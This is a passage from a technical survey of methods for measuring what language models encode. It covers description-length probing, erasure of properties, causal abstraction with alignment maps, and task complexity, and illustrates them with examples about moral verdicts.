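Voita and Titov divide an online code into a data part and a model part. The data part is the number of bits that would be needed to send all the labels if Bob had the final probe from the start. For either property, this is 1,024 × 0.47, or about 480 bits. The model part is the remainder, 13 bits for harm and 184 for justification.

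Treating the remainder as the number of bits needed to describe the probe is an interpretation, because every bit that Alice sends encodes a label. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives this interpretation some support. It proves that the expected remainder is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, provided that the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly. That condition is a problem for moral verdicts, because where people disagree about similar stories, a probe can fit every verdict only by memorizing some of them.

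### Results on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, in which each word has a fixed random label. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a type that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. There were about 950,000 labels to send, for which a uniform code would take more than 5,000 kilobits (thousands of bits). The results were:

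| ELMo layer | Task | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Control | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Control | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Control | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

Layer 0 contains ELMo's context-free word vectors. The probe was more accurate there on the random control labels than on the real ones, because a word determines its control label but not always its part of speech. The codes gave the opposite result. In the variational code, the control labels took 1.6 times as many bits as the real ones on layer 0 and 5.5 times as many on layer 1.

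The variational probes used a prior that favours removing units, so training also showed how large a probe each task required. On layer 0, the probe for the real task kept 406 of the 1,024 inputs and hidden layers of 33 and 49 units, while the probe for the control task kept 427 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 137 units. On layer 1, the real-task probe kept 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, while the control probe kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units. The control probes kept seven to eight times as many weights as the real-task probes. Hewitt and Liang had to try different sizes by hand to find that a small hidden layer was enough for parts of speech.

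The ordering by code length was also stable. Voita and Titov tried ten probes, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, the control task had higher accuracy than the real task with eight of the ten probes, but its code was longer with all ten. Changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, from 97.48% against 97.31% to 97.38% against 97.48%, but the two layers' code lengths still differed clearly.

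The size of the gap was less stable. On layer 1, the variational code for the real task stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits in all ten settings, but the code for the control task ranged from 468 to 648 kilobits, with the smallest probes at the top of the range. Small probes were worse at memorizing, so the control task's random labels took more bits to encode. The choice of probe still affects description length when the labels have little pattern.

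### Trained and random models

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. Probes on the random version were surprisingly accurate, with 95.7% on parts of speech compared with 97.8% for the trained model. These are the codes for four of the seven tasks, in kilobits:

| Task | Variational: layer 0 | Trained layer 1 | Random layer 1 | Online: layer 0 | Trained layer 1 | Random layer 1 |
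|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 483 | 209 | 273 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Types of phrase | 1,181 | 603 | 877 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 411 | 228 | 306 | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) | 57 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 51 | 65 |

The trained layer 1 had the shorter code on every task. But random layers also shortened most codes, because they mix in information from neighbouring words even without training.

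The two kinds of code agree on most of the rankings but not on how much of the improvement comes from training, so Voita and Titov's conclusion that the codes agree is only partly right. For semantic roles, the random layer saves 105 kilobits over the word vectors in the variational code, which is 57% of what the trained layer saves. In the online code it saves only 16 kilobits, or 9%. For coreference on layer 2, the variational code is shorter for the random model (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8), while the online code is clearly shorter for the trained model. A researcher measuring how much a model learned about who wronged whom could therefore get quite different results depending on the code.

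Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) made this comparison in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*. They applied the online code to BERT, RoBERTa and similar models, using the gender of people described in short biographies as the label. In every model, gender was easiest to compress from the final layer, but just before the models' last layers, the random versions gave better compression than the trained ones. Some methods for removing gender bias reduced the bias in a model's outputs while making gender easier to read from its representations.

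### The loss-data curve

The total length of a code depends on how many labels Alice has to send. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that this can change which representation comes out best. Their argument uses the loss-data curve, which plots L(n), the expected loss on new examples of a probe trained on n labels, against n. Several of the usual measures are features of this curve:

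- A probe's loss after training on a fixed dataset is the height of the curve at one value of n.
- Mutual information depends on the height that the curve approaches as n grows without limit, if the probe can represent the true probabilities.
- The online description length is the area under the curve from zero to n.

If the representation doesn't fully determine the label, the curve never reaches zero and the area under it keeps growing as labels are added. In the example with 1,024 stories, another 1,024 labels would add 480 bits to both codes, although the probe would learn nothing more. The extra bits spent while the probe is still learning therefore dominate the total when there are few labels, and the final loss dominates when there are many.

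Whitney and colleagues illustrate the problem with a parity task, a larger version of the earlier example of the doctor and the patient. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are 1. One representation of the input is a single bit that usually equals the label, and the other is the raw string. Suppose d is 1,000 and the single bit is right 90% of the time. With the single bit, each label takes 0.47 bits to encode from the start. With the raw string, a reader that can solve systems of linear equations learns nothing useful until it has seen about 1,000 labels, and then predicts every label perfectly. The single bit therefore gives the shorter code up to about 2,100 labels, after which the raw string does. For 500 labels, the code is 235 bits long with the single bit and 500 with the raw string, while for 10,000 labels the lengths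 are 4,690 and about 1,000.

The same thing happened with ELMo. Whitney and colleagues used Voita and Titov's part-of-speech task and measured loss in nats, each of which is 1.44 bits:

| Labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Final loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Description length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Final loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Description length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

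Layer 0 had the shortest description length with 461 labels but by far the longest with all the labels. Voita and Titov's finding that layer 1 is best therefore depends on having a large dataset. Datasets of moral verdicts are often much smaller, and a ranking based on a few hundred verdicts could favour a representation that a probe learns from quickly but that limits how well the probe can do with more labels.

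### Surplus description length and sample complexity

To avoid this dependence, Whitney and colleagues fix the quality of the predictor instead of the number of labels. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, the highest average loss that would count as solving the task. Surplus description length is the total loss above the tolerance during learning:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

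This is the area between the loss-data curve and a horizontal line at height ε. The ε sample complexity is simpler. It is the smallest number of labels that brings the expected loss down to the tolerance:

εSC = min {n : L(n) ≤ ε}

In the example with 1,024 stories, suppose the tolerance is 0.47 bits, the loss of a 90% accurate probe. The surplus description length is then 13 bits for harm and 184 bits for justification. Among the sizes in the table, the sample complexity is 32 labels for harm and 512 for justification. Sending another 1,024 labels changes none of these numbers.

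Some papers try to account for dataset size by comparing the length of the online code with that of the uniform code, including *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026) and *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025). This makes results easier to compare, but the ratio still changes with dataset size. For justification, the code takes 65% as many bits as the uniform code with 1,024 labels and 56% with 2,048.

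On ELMo, with a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the probe needed about 238,000 labels on layer 1 and 475,000 on layer 2. The surplus description lengths were 2,765 and 7,070 nats. Layer 0 never reached the tolerance, so Whitney and colleagues could report only that it needed more labels than they had. With just 461 labels, no layer reached the tolerance, so the sample complexity showed that it was too early to choose a layer.

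Sample complexity fits the earlier comparison of the effort needed with and without a model. The number of labels a model replaces is the sample complexity of the raw text minus that of the model's representations.

The choice of tolerance can also decide the ranking. In the parity example, a tolerance of 0.5 bits gives the single noisy bit a surplus of zero and the raw string a surplus of about 500 bits. At a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the raw string's surplus is about 900 bits and the noisy bit's is infinite, because a predictor using only the noisy bit can never reach that tolerance. A tolerance is more useful than a dataset size because it reflects how accurate the predictor must be for its purpose. Whitney and colleagues suggest basing it on the requirements of the system that will use the predictor or, for research benchmarks, on the loss of a large model trained on the raw data.

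The tolerance must also be achievable. Where people disagree, even a perfect forecaster has some loss, and any tolerance below that loss makes both measures infinite for every representation.

A more recent measure needs no tolerance. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss that the final model actually achieves on test data:

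EDL = L_online − n × (average test loss of the final model)

For the two properties of the stories, this again gives 13 and 184 bits. The measure was designed for fine-tuning, in which the language model itself continues training on the labeled examples, to test whether this training teaches the model something new or brings out something it already had. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 study that applies the measure, found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance.

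If a pretrained model already encodes people's moral verdicts in an accessible form, its excess description length on those verdicts should be small. But the value can also be small because the model failed to learn them. Donoway and colleagues prove that random labels have an expected excess description length of zero, because training on them doesn't improve predictions on new examples. Only the final test loss can distinguish between the two cases.

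### What description length leaves out

Description length counts the bits in the labels and the predictor. It takes the representations as given, so it omits the effort of pretraining the model and running it on each story. Task complexity covers more of the work because it counts the length of a complete program that uses the model.

Running time doesn't count toward the total either. In the online code, Alice and Bob both train a new probe after every block, but the length of the code doesn't depend on how long the training takes.

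The search for a good probe also adds almost nothing to the description length. Pagani and colleagues ran 100 trials to find the training settings that gave the shortest code. Telling Bob which of 100 agreed settings to use would take fewer than 7 bits, but finding the best one takes a hundred times as much training. A two-part code can leave out far more computation, because it uses the best parameters that exist, even if nobody could find them, as with the private key in the RSA example. The online code is stricter, since it gets shorter only if the agreed training procedure finds the pattern.

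Information that Alice and Bob share in advance, including any already in their probe before training, also adds nothing to the description length. The probe's starting point therefore needs to be chosen as carefully as V. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures also depend on the probing algorithm, and suggest that future work combine several algorithms.

Description length also leaves out the effort of obtaining and checking the labels. A yes-or-no verdict takes at most one bit under the uniform code, whether one person gave it at a glance or a panel debated it for a day. Random mistakes in the verdicts make the code longer because no probe can predict them, but consistent mistakes can make it shorter. If a panel always condemned theft by strangers and always excused theft by relatives, a probe could learn the rule from a few examples and the verdicts would compress very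 well, even if the panel would have rejected the rule on reflection.

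## Information a probe can read and information the model uses

The measures so far describe what a reader can get from a model, but not whether the model uses that information. A network may carry a property of the text from layer to layer simply because training didn't remove it, and a probe can read the property whether or not it affects the output. Someone who only wants to predict a panel's verdicts can ignore the difference, because the probe is just as accurate either way. The difference matters for claims about how the model reaches a judgement, such as whether it uses information about consent when it answers a question about a doctor and a patient.

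Researchers test whether a model uses information by changing a representation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Gilg and colleagues added a probe's direction to a chat model's activations, which changed which task the model chose. Other experiments erase the information or replace it with the corresponding information from another input.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if BERT uses a word's part of speech to predict words, erasing that information from its final representations should make the predictions worse. They erased each property with a method called iterative nullspace projection:

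1. Train a linear probe with weights W to predict the property.
2. Project every representation onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors h for which Wh = 0. The probe now gives the same output for every word.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.

They then fed the altered vectors to the layer that predicts words. Deleting many directions does damage whatever they encode, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT originally predicted 94% of words correctly, with the words themselves visible in the input. These are the results, with accuracies in percent:

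| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word prediction, random directions deleted | Word prediction, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
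| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases with over 80% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers had already used it. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure hurt predictions, though six is too few to establish much.

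Part of speech gives the clearest evidence of use. Erasing the 12 broad types lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4.5 for erasing random directions. When the researchers supplied the erased labels as an extra input and retrained the last layer, accuracy rose to 97%. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall in accuracy to 7% suggests, because the method deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and deleting as many random ones lowered accuracy nearly as much.

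The answer also depended on the task. When the word to predict was hidden, as in BERT's pretraining, erasing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively. Erasing random directions instead lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, so BERT may use this information slightly after all.

### Why deleting one direction does not test use

*Refit the Probe*, by Yuhang Jiang, shows that deleting only the single direction a probe found doesn't reveal whether the model needs the information, because the information is still there. Researchers often use this shortcut, taking a large fall in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the information and no fall as evidence that it doesn't.

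Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five architectures on three tracking tasks: whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even (parity), the order of three objects as they change places, and how deeply brackets are nested. Each combination of architecture and task had four training runs, for a total of 60 networks. After deleting a probe's direction from a layer, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's.

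For example, suppose a layer consists of two numbers that both store the same yes-or-no property y, so h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first. Deleting the first copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the rest of the network uses the first copy, its accuracy falls sharply even though the layer still contains y. If it uses the second, its accuracy stays the same, even though the network may need y to do the task.

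On parity and the three objects, deleting one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to delete up to 100 of each layer's 128 dimensions, and measured the loss as a share of each network's advantage over guessing. In nine of the ten combinations, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of that advantage. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. On parity, two fine-tuned pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 71% and 89%. These two figures probably understate how much the models use the information the probes read, because in most pretrained runs a linear probe could still beat guessing when Jiang stopped at 256 directions.

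On the bracket task, the probe on Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting a probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, where performance fell by 30 points.

Iterative erasure stops when no linear probe can read the property, but the model's own layers are not linear and may still be able to use it. In the earlier example of the doctor and the patient, suppose a layer stores only whether the patient asked for treatment (a) and whether the doctor gave it (b). The doctor went against the patient's wishes if a XOR b is true. A linear probe can't read a XOR b from these two bits, so the method would stop at once and delete nothing, and the next layer could still compute it. Jiang notes that when other researchers erased information so that one kind of non-linear probe could not read it, another kind still could. Claims that information is present or erased therefore hold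 only for the kind of reader specified.

### Swapping information between inputs

Swapping can also test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, including its intermediate steps. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network always have corresponding effects.

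In the doctor example, the algorithm might find a (the patient's choice) and b (the doctor's action), then compute a XOR b. Suppose the patient asked for treatment and received it in the base story, but refused it in the source story. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base story but sets a to its value from the source story. The patient's choice is now refusal while the doctor's action is still treatment, so the algorithm outputs that the doctor went against the patient's wishes. The researcher makes the corresponding swap inside the network and checks whether the network gives the same output. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps, on test cases, for which the two outputs match.

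The researcher must first decide which part of the network's activations corresponds to a. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then assign some of the coordinates to each variable. If D keeps the coordinates assigned to a and sets the others to zero, and I leaves every coordinate unchanged, the swapped activation is

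ĥ = φ⁻¹(D φ(h_source) + (I − D) φ(h_base))

A claim that a network represents certain variables also specifies which coordinates represent each one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

The usual method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network's weights fixed and trains φ so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes its use on a network trained for hierarchical equality. The network sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects match in both pairs or neither, rather than in just one. The expected algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. No grouping of the network's neurons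 fitted this algorithm, but rotating the coordinates of a layer revealed it.

Swaps can also create activations that the network never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If all natural activations lie in a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal position of a point on the right edge with the vertical position of a point on the top edge gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. The paper reports such shifts in three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate pathways that normal inputs never use, and these may produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

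### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

Causal evidence might seem to avoid the problem of decoding cost, since it depends on what the network does and not on what a probe can learn. But the alignment map is itself a decoder. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function of each layer, a perfect alignment exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The theorem assumes that:

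- the possible inputs are countable, meaning that they can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs have different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the network clearly favour that answer;
- the network is large enough to match each of the algorithm's variables with a neuron, in the right order, and have at least one neuron to spare in every layer;
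- the network solves the task.

The swapped values must also come from running the network on real inputs, as they do in practice. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for language models. The second assumption is the same premise that makes mutual information uninformative. The third can fail, because a language model may have tokens it can never rank first, but this seems rare.

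The doctor example shows how the proof works. Suppose we number the stories, and φ maps the activation for story 17 to the coordinates (17, 17) and the activation for story 48 to (48, 48). Each coordinate alone then identifies the story. We assign the first coordinate to a, the variable for whether the patient asked for treatment. The story's number determines the value of a, so the first coordinate encodes a, as the definition requires.

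Suppose the patient in story 17 asked for treatment and received it, while the patient in story 48 refused. Swapping a from story 48 into story 17 gives (48, 17). No story has these coordinates, so φ⁻¹ can send them to any unused activation. After the swap, the algorithm's answer is that the doctor went against the patient's wishes, so we choose an activation from which the network gives that answer. There are uncountably many such activations and only countably many mixed pairs, so we can give each pair its own activation and keep φ invertible. The full proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry forward the effects of earlier swaps.

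Whoever builds this map has to write the algorithm's answers into it, as with the labels on Aaronson's waterfall. Geiger and colleagues consider the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

The construction would still work if swapped activations had to stay close to natural ones. If the network clearly gives the required answer for some real story, it gives the same answer for every activation close enough to that story's, because small changes to an activation have small effects on the output. The map can send (48, 17) to one of these nearby activations.

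### Perfect alignment with untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: selections of individual neurons, linear maps that rotate or reflect the coordinates, and invertible neural networks of various sizes. On a network trained for hierarchical equality, the linear maps were much less accurate at the third layer than at earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the two comparisons are hard to find there. The non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate at every layer. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex maps were more than 80% accurate on a task with only two possible answers.

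They also tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification. In a typical input, two friends named Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

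These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained Pythia model can't identify who received the mango, but its activations preserve the names and their order. The map must have learned during its own training to turn these into activations that make the model output the right name.

All three kinds of map failed on a third algorithm for hierarchical equality, with results near 50%. This algorithm copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the activations do identify the first object, and they attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their invertible networks. Some maps that exist are therefore much harder to find than others.

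Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly, but non-linear maps may carry out the algorithm themselves. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition to locate variables in language models, where some entries already used non-linear maps.

### Allowing only linear maps

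Most researchers use linear maps, for which the theorem doesn't hold. They usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes a concept as a direction in its activations. Under this hypothesis, moving an activation along the direction strengthens the concept's influence on the output, and projecting the activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which applies to all concepts, from a weaker one that applies only to some. Linear probes and experiments that steer models along single directions provide good support for the weaker version.

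The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis has counterexamples. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols store each symbol as a direction and its position as the length of the vector along that direction. When a symbol occurs twice, both copies lie on the same line, so no linear map can give each its own coordinates. Language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These cases are less clear because a linear map can still find the plane containing the circle, though no single direction in that plane represents the day. A model trained on the board game Othello seemed to encode the board non-linearly until later work found a linear encoding.

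In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly. This gives only limited support for linear maps, since most searches have looked only for linear representations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, also searches linear subspaces, though it notes that a feature could instead be an angle or a magnitude. Barez and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

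Even a linear map may learn part of the task from its training data. Sutter and colleagues found that some linear maps scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the maps further, defining representations through linear maps that never lengthen a vector.

### Testing the map on new kinds of input

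Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, every network implements every suitable algorithm in a minimal sense, because the swaps control the output as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that not every such alignment is an explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in untested cases. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly after an incidental change to the task, such as giving a price in Turkish lira.

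This requirement rules out maps that merely store answers, like the one in the proof. It also exposes a weakness in the results on indirect object identification. Sutter and colleagues found that a map had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data.

But a map can pass an ordinary test on new examples without revealing anything about the network. In the hierarchical equality task, the test cases were new because the objects were random vectors, yet maps on untrained networks still exceeded 80%. A convincing test needs inputs of a different kind, and the researcher has to decide how different they should be. For moral judgements, a researcher could train a map on stories about theft and test it on stories about medical consent, then repeat the test on an untrained copy of the model. If the map worked equally well there, it would have learned the rule from its own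 training.

### Reporting accuracy against complexity

Researchers can also report the accuracy of maps at several levels of complexity, as Pareto probing does for probes. Sutter and colleagues did this for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model at successive stages of pretraining. The model began to learn indirect object identification only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map reached almost perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training, so its accuracy alone can't be used to tell what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. Linear maps came close only once training was complete, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance.

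Training therefore changed the complexity of the map that the reader needed. This is the same comparison as how much work it takes to answer with and without a model, with the untrained network as the baseline. But complexity need not fall steadily. The four-layer map did worse around step 1,000 than before or after, and the fully trained versions of the two smallest models were harder to align than their random versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training had squeezed those models' activations into a shape that made the relevant information hard for the map to recover.

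Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth, and recommend judging case by case. In value extraction, the intended use can fix the required accuracy, which leaves only complexity to compare. The number of layers is a crude measure of complexity, because two maps with the same number of layers can differ greatly in width and in how much they have learned from their training data. Measuring complexity in bits would put linear maps, neural networks and ordinary programs on the same scale.

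## Task complexity: how many bits it takes to use what a model learned

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares every kind of reader by counting the bits in a complete program that performs a task. The pretrained model's weights don't count toward the program's length, and the program may use them in any way, such as prompting the model, training it further or attaching new weights to it. If access to the model allows a much shorter program, the model has supplied information that the program would otherwise have to contain.

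### Defining task complexity

A task T consists of a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function S(x, y) that rates output y for input x. For school arithmetic, S is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A program's score is its average rating, E[S(x, P(x))]. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

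C(T_δ) = min {|P| : score(P) ≥ δ}

The conditional complexity C(T_δ|θ) is the same minimum for programs that also receive the model's weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ|θ)

This is the earlier comparison of costs with and without a model, with program length as the cost.

The information lies between 0 and K(θ) + c, where K(θ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the weights and c is a constant. It can't be negative because a program can ignore the weights, so C(T_δ|θ) ≤ C(T_δ). It can't exceed K(θ) + c because a program without access to the model can include a copy of it, so C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ|θ) + K(θ) + c. The upper bound resolves the problem of untrained networks. If a short script generates a network's random weights from a 256-bit seed, K(θ) is at most a few thousand bits, so the network can't contain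 much information about any task, even if its activations preserve every detail of the text. As with description length, the catalogue of serial numbers contributes nothing.

Unlike description length probing, task complexity counts everything needed to turn a new input into an output, including the code that runs the model. It also allows readers other than probes, such as a written question. "Did the doctor respect the patient's wishes?" takes 352 bits as plain text, while a linear probe with 1,000 weights takes 16,000 bits. If the model answers it well, the question is a much shorter reader than the probe.

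### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Vergara-Browne and colleagues designed the measure to make the superficial alignment hypothesis precise. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it which formats to use with people. "Alignment" here means adapting a model to users and tasks. To test the hypothesis, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, on 43% of test prompts.

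Other researchers defended the hypothesis by showing that they could adapt a model by changing very few weights or only its prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all these results as ways of finding short programs. They call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ|θ) ≤ b. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are complex without the model, but the model is adaptable to them with a small b and a high δ.

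They found no principled way to decide what counts as a small program or a high score, so they plot the best score they can reach at each program length. This adaptability curve is similar to the frontiers in Pareto probing.

### Building and measuring the programs

The programs are Python scripts with files of text or weights attached. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build them in three ways:

- A prompt program stores a few solved examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and places them before each new question.
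- A data program stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers any questions.
- An adapter program stores new weights. The main method, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. This adds r(d_in + d_out) weights for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, and each weight takes 16 bits. A Bayesian version also learns how many weights to keep and how precisely to store them.

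The model itself compresses the stored text through arithmetic coding, which uses about as many bits for each token as the model's log loss on it. If all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely, each would take about 17 bits, but a token that the model gives a 50% probability takes only 1. A data program has the same model, so it can decompress a batch, train on it and move on to the next, much as Alice and Bob do in the online code. Examples that the model already predicts well therefore add little to the program's length.

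The script takes 3,704 bits in a prompt program, 2,832 in a data program and 8,376 in a LoRA program.

### How short the programs are

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, using checkpoints from the end of the main pretraining stage. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the unadapted models solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. In translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The third task, IFEval, tests whether answers follow rules a script can check, such as avoiding commas. All three models reached their best IFEval scores with programs of slightly over 10⁷ bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. By comparison, Olmo3-7B's pretraining data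 was about 24 terabytes.

The two shortest programs probably consist mostly of script. Most of the shortest programs on the curves are prompt programs, and if these two are as well, their compressed prompts take only 654 and 288 bits. Even a program with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits, so the programs' total lengths are a poor measure of exactly how much task information the model lacked.

Data programs usually did best at medium lengths and adapter programs at the longest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried combining the two by storing a few batches of examples and numbers that set how strongly each batch changed each layer. This did not improve the curves.

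### What post-training changes

Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training on instructions, preferences and problems with checkable answers. To separate the effects of the two stages, Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared random, pretrained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. No program brought the random Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. The pretrained version reached 67.6%, but needed a program of 5 × 10⁶ bits to do so. For the post-trained models, program length hardly affected the score beyond 10⁴ bits.

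The measured contrast is even greater for SmolLM3, but it is probably overstated. SmolLM3 levelled off on GSM8K only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes), with a best score of 58.4%, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. SmolLM3 itself is roughly that size at 16 bits per parameter, so the program appears to store an entire fine-tuned copy of the model. A much shorter program should be able to produce the same copy by storing the compressed training set, about 3 × 10⁷ bits, and repeating the fine-tuning. Post-training would then have cut the number of bits needed for good performance by a factor of thousands, not millions.

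Part of this effect may come from practice on the same tasks, because both models' post-training data included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. To check this, Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They plot the results as curves but don't give numbers for how much of the effect remains.

Post-training takes a lot of data, even if it teaches the model nothing new. Olmo3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, or 180 gigabytes of text. The developer post-trains the model once, and the result becomes part of θ, so it doesn't add to the length of later users' programs.

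Post-training can also make information harder to get by asking. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions on two kinds of judgement for which probes could read the right answer from the models' activations. When asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the post-trained models did worse on average. When asked whether statements containing negations were true, several pretrained models answered poorly, and post-training fixed their answers. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about the authorship of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it tended to swap the human and AI labels. A short program that works on one kind of text can therefore give reversed answers on another.

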